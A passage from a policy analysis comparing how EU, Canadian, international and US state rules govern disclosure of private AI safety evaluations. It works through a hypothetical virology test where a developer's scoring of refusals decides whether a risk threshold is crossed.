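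Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can also demand access to a model and test it, either itself or through independent experts, a legal right that the government institutes in Britain and the United States lack. This power is meant for particular cases, such as when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission could put its own private questions to the model, which would check the developer's conclusion but would not show whether the developer's test was sound.

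### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Official guidance recommends disclosing more than the American laws require. Canada's AI safety institute favours selective disclosure. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute says evaluators should at least state a test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest.

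Evaluators should explain how they created and validated the questions, and provide descriptive data and possibly synthetic examples, instead of releasing a hazardous dataset. The institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers, who may need detailed findings to fix a model. This resembles the European arrangement, except that the evaluator decides what each group gets.

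The institute also recommends withholding part of a test, but warns that a small holdout won't help much because developers can generate similar training data from the published part. It doesn't specify how much to withhold.

In July 2026, the international network, whose members include the EU and the United States, completed its document on how to run a test. It recommends keeping the full record of every run, including the model's inputs and outputs, the version of the test software and all the settings, because otherwise third parties may be unable to verify the conclusions. This recommendation is close to the duty that New York dropped. The document also tells evaluators to inspect a test's questions where possible, but they can't if the owner of a private test refuses.

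Some advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would make the score on a small private test less precise. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model. The network suggests that they do this on 70–80% of the questions and use the remaining 20–30% for the final score, so that the prompts aren't fitted to the questions that count. If a test had 322 questions, like the original VCT, this would leave between 64 and 97 for the final score. At a score of 50%, the margin of error would rise from about 5.5 percentage points to between 10 and 12.

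Both documents draw on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. One of its aims is comparability, which includes marking every model's answers by the same rules.

Guidance like this could become binding indirectly, because all three states require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer that promised in its framework to keep the records the network recommends, and then deleted them, could face a fine. It could avoid that risk by promising less, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework vague.

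In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is also voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking that promise.

### One private test under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer licenses a private virology test with 300 questions. Its new model answers 135 correctly, refuses 24 and gets the rest wrong. The developer counts the refusals as wrong, so the model scores 45%. The developer's threshold for concern is 50%, so it releases the model with ordinary protections. If it had counted the refusals as right, the score would have been 53%, above the threshold.

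| Rules | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for a developer that signed the code | A high-level summary, with exceptions | The unredacted report, sample questions and answers, and more on request | No general audit, but independent evaluators usually test the model |
| California | A summary of the assessment and results | The same summary | No audit required |
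| New York, from 2027 | A summary of the assessment and results | The same summary, unless the new office asks for more | No audit required |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | A summary and a redacted audit report | The same documents | Unredacted materials, possibly only on the developer's premises |

In California or New York, the developer could truthfully write that its model scored below the threshold on an outside organisation's virology test, and that might well be enough for a summary. Readers would not learn that 24 refusals had decided the result. They also couldn't work out the margin of error, which is about 5.6 points, wide enough to include the threshold even without the refusals.

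Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor might argue that leaving out the refusals was misleading. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Counting refusals as wrong answers is common, so the developer would have a good defence. Someone would also have to tell the attorney general about the refusals.

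The AI Office would be better placed to notice refusals, even if the developer's report didn't mention them. Each random sample would have an 8% chance of containing one, so five samples would include at least one about 34% of the time. If the office asked for 50 samples, the chance would be about 98%. To judge whether the other answers were right, it would also need the answer key and somebody who knows virology. The developer might not have the key if the test's owner did the scoring, and the developer's licence to use the test might restrict what it can share.

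In Illinois, an auditor could read the full results and would probably see the refusals. If the developer had promised in its framework to count refusals as correct answers when applying its threshold, the auditor should report a violation. If the framework didn't mention refusals, the developer could have complied with it fully, and the auditor could object only that the published summary was misleading.

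### Has anyone enforced these rules?

No regulator or court appears to have publicly decided whether a developer disclosed enough about a private test. Only California's law and the EU's enforcement powers were in force by the autumn of 2026, and the EU's were just weeks old. Nobody knows yet how short a summary can be, or how a court would treat a redaction that the developer justified as protecting public safety.

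The possible penalties differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough for the rules on test summaries to apply, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Members of the public can't sue under the New York or Illinois acts. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could change how a company reports its tests, if the AI Office has staff who can recognise an inadequate report on a virology test.
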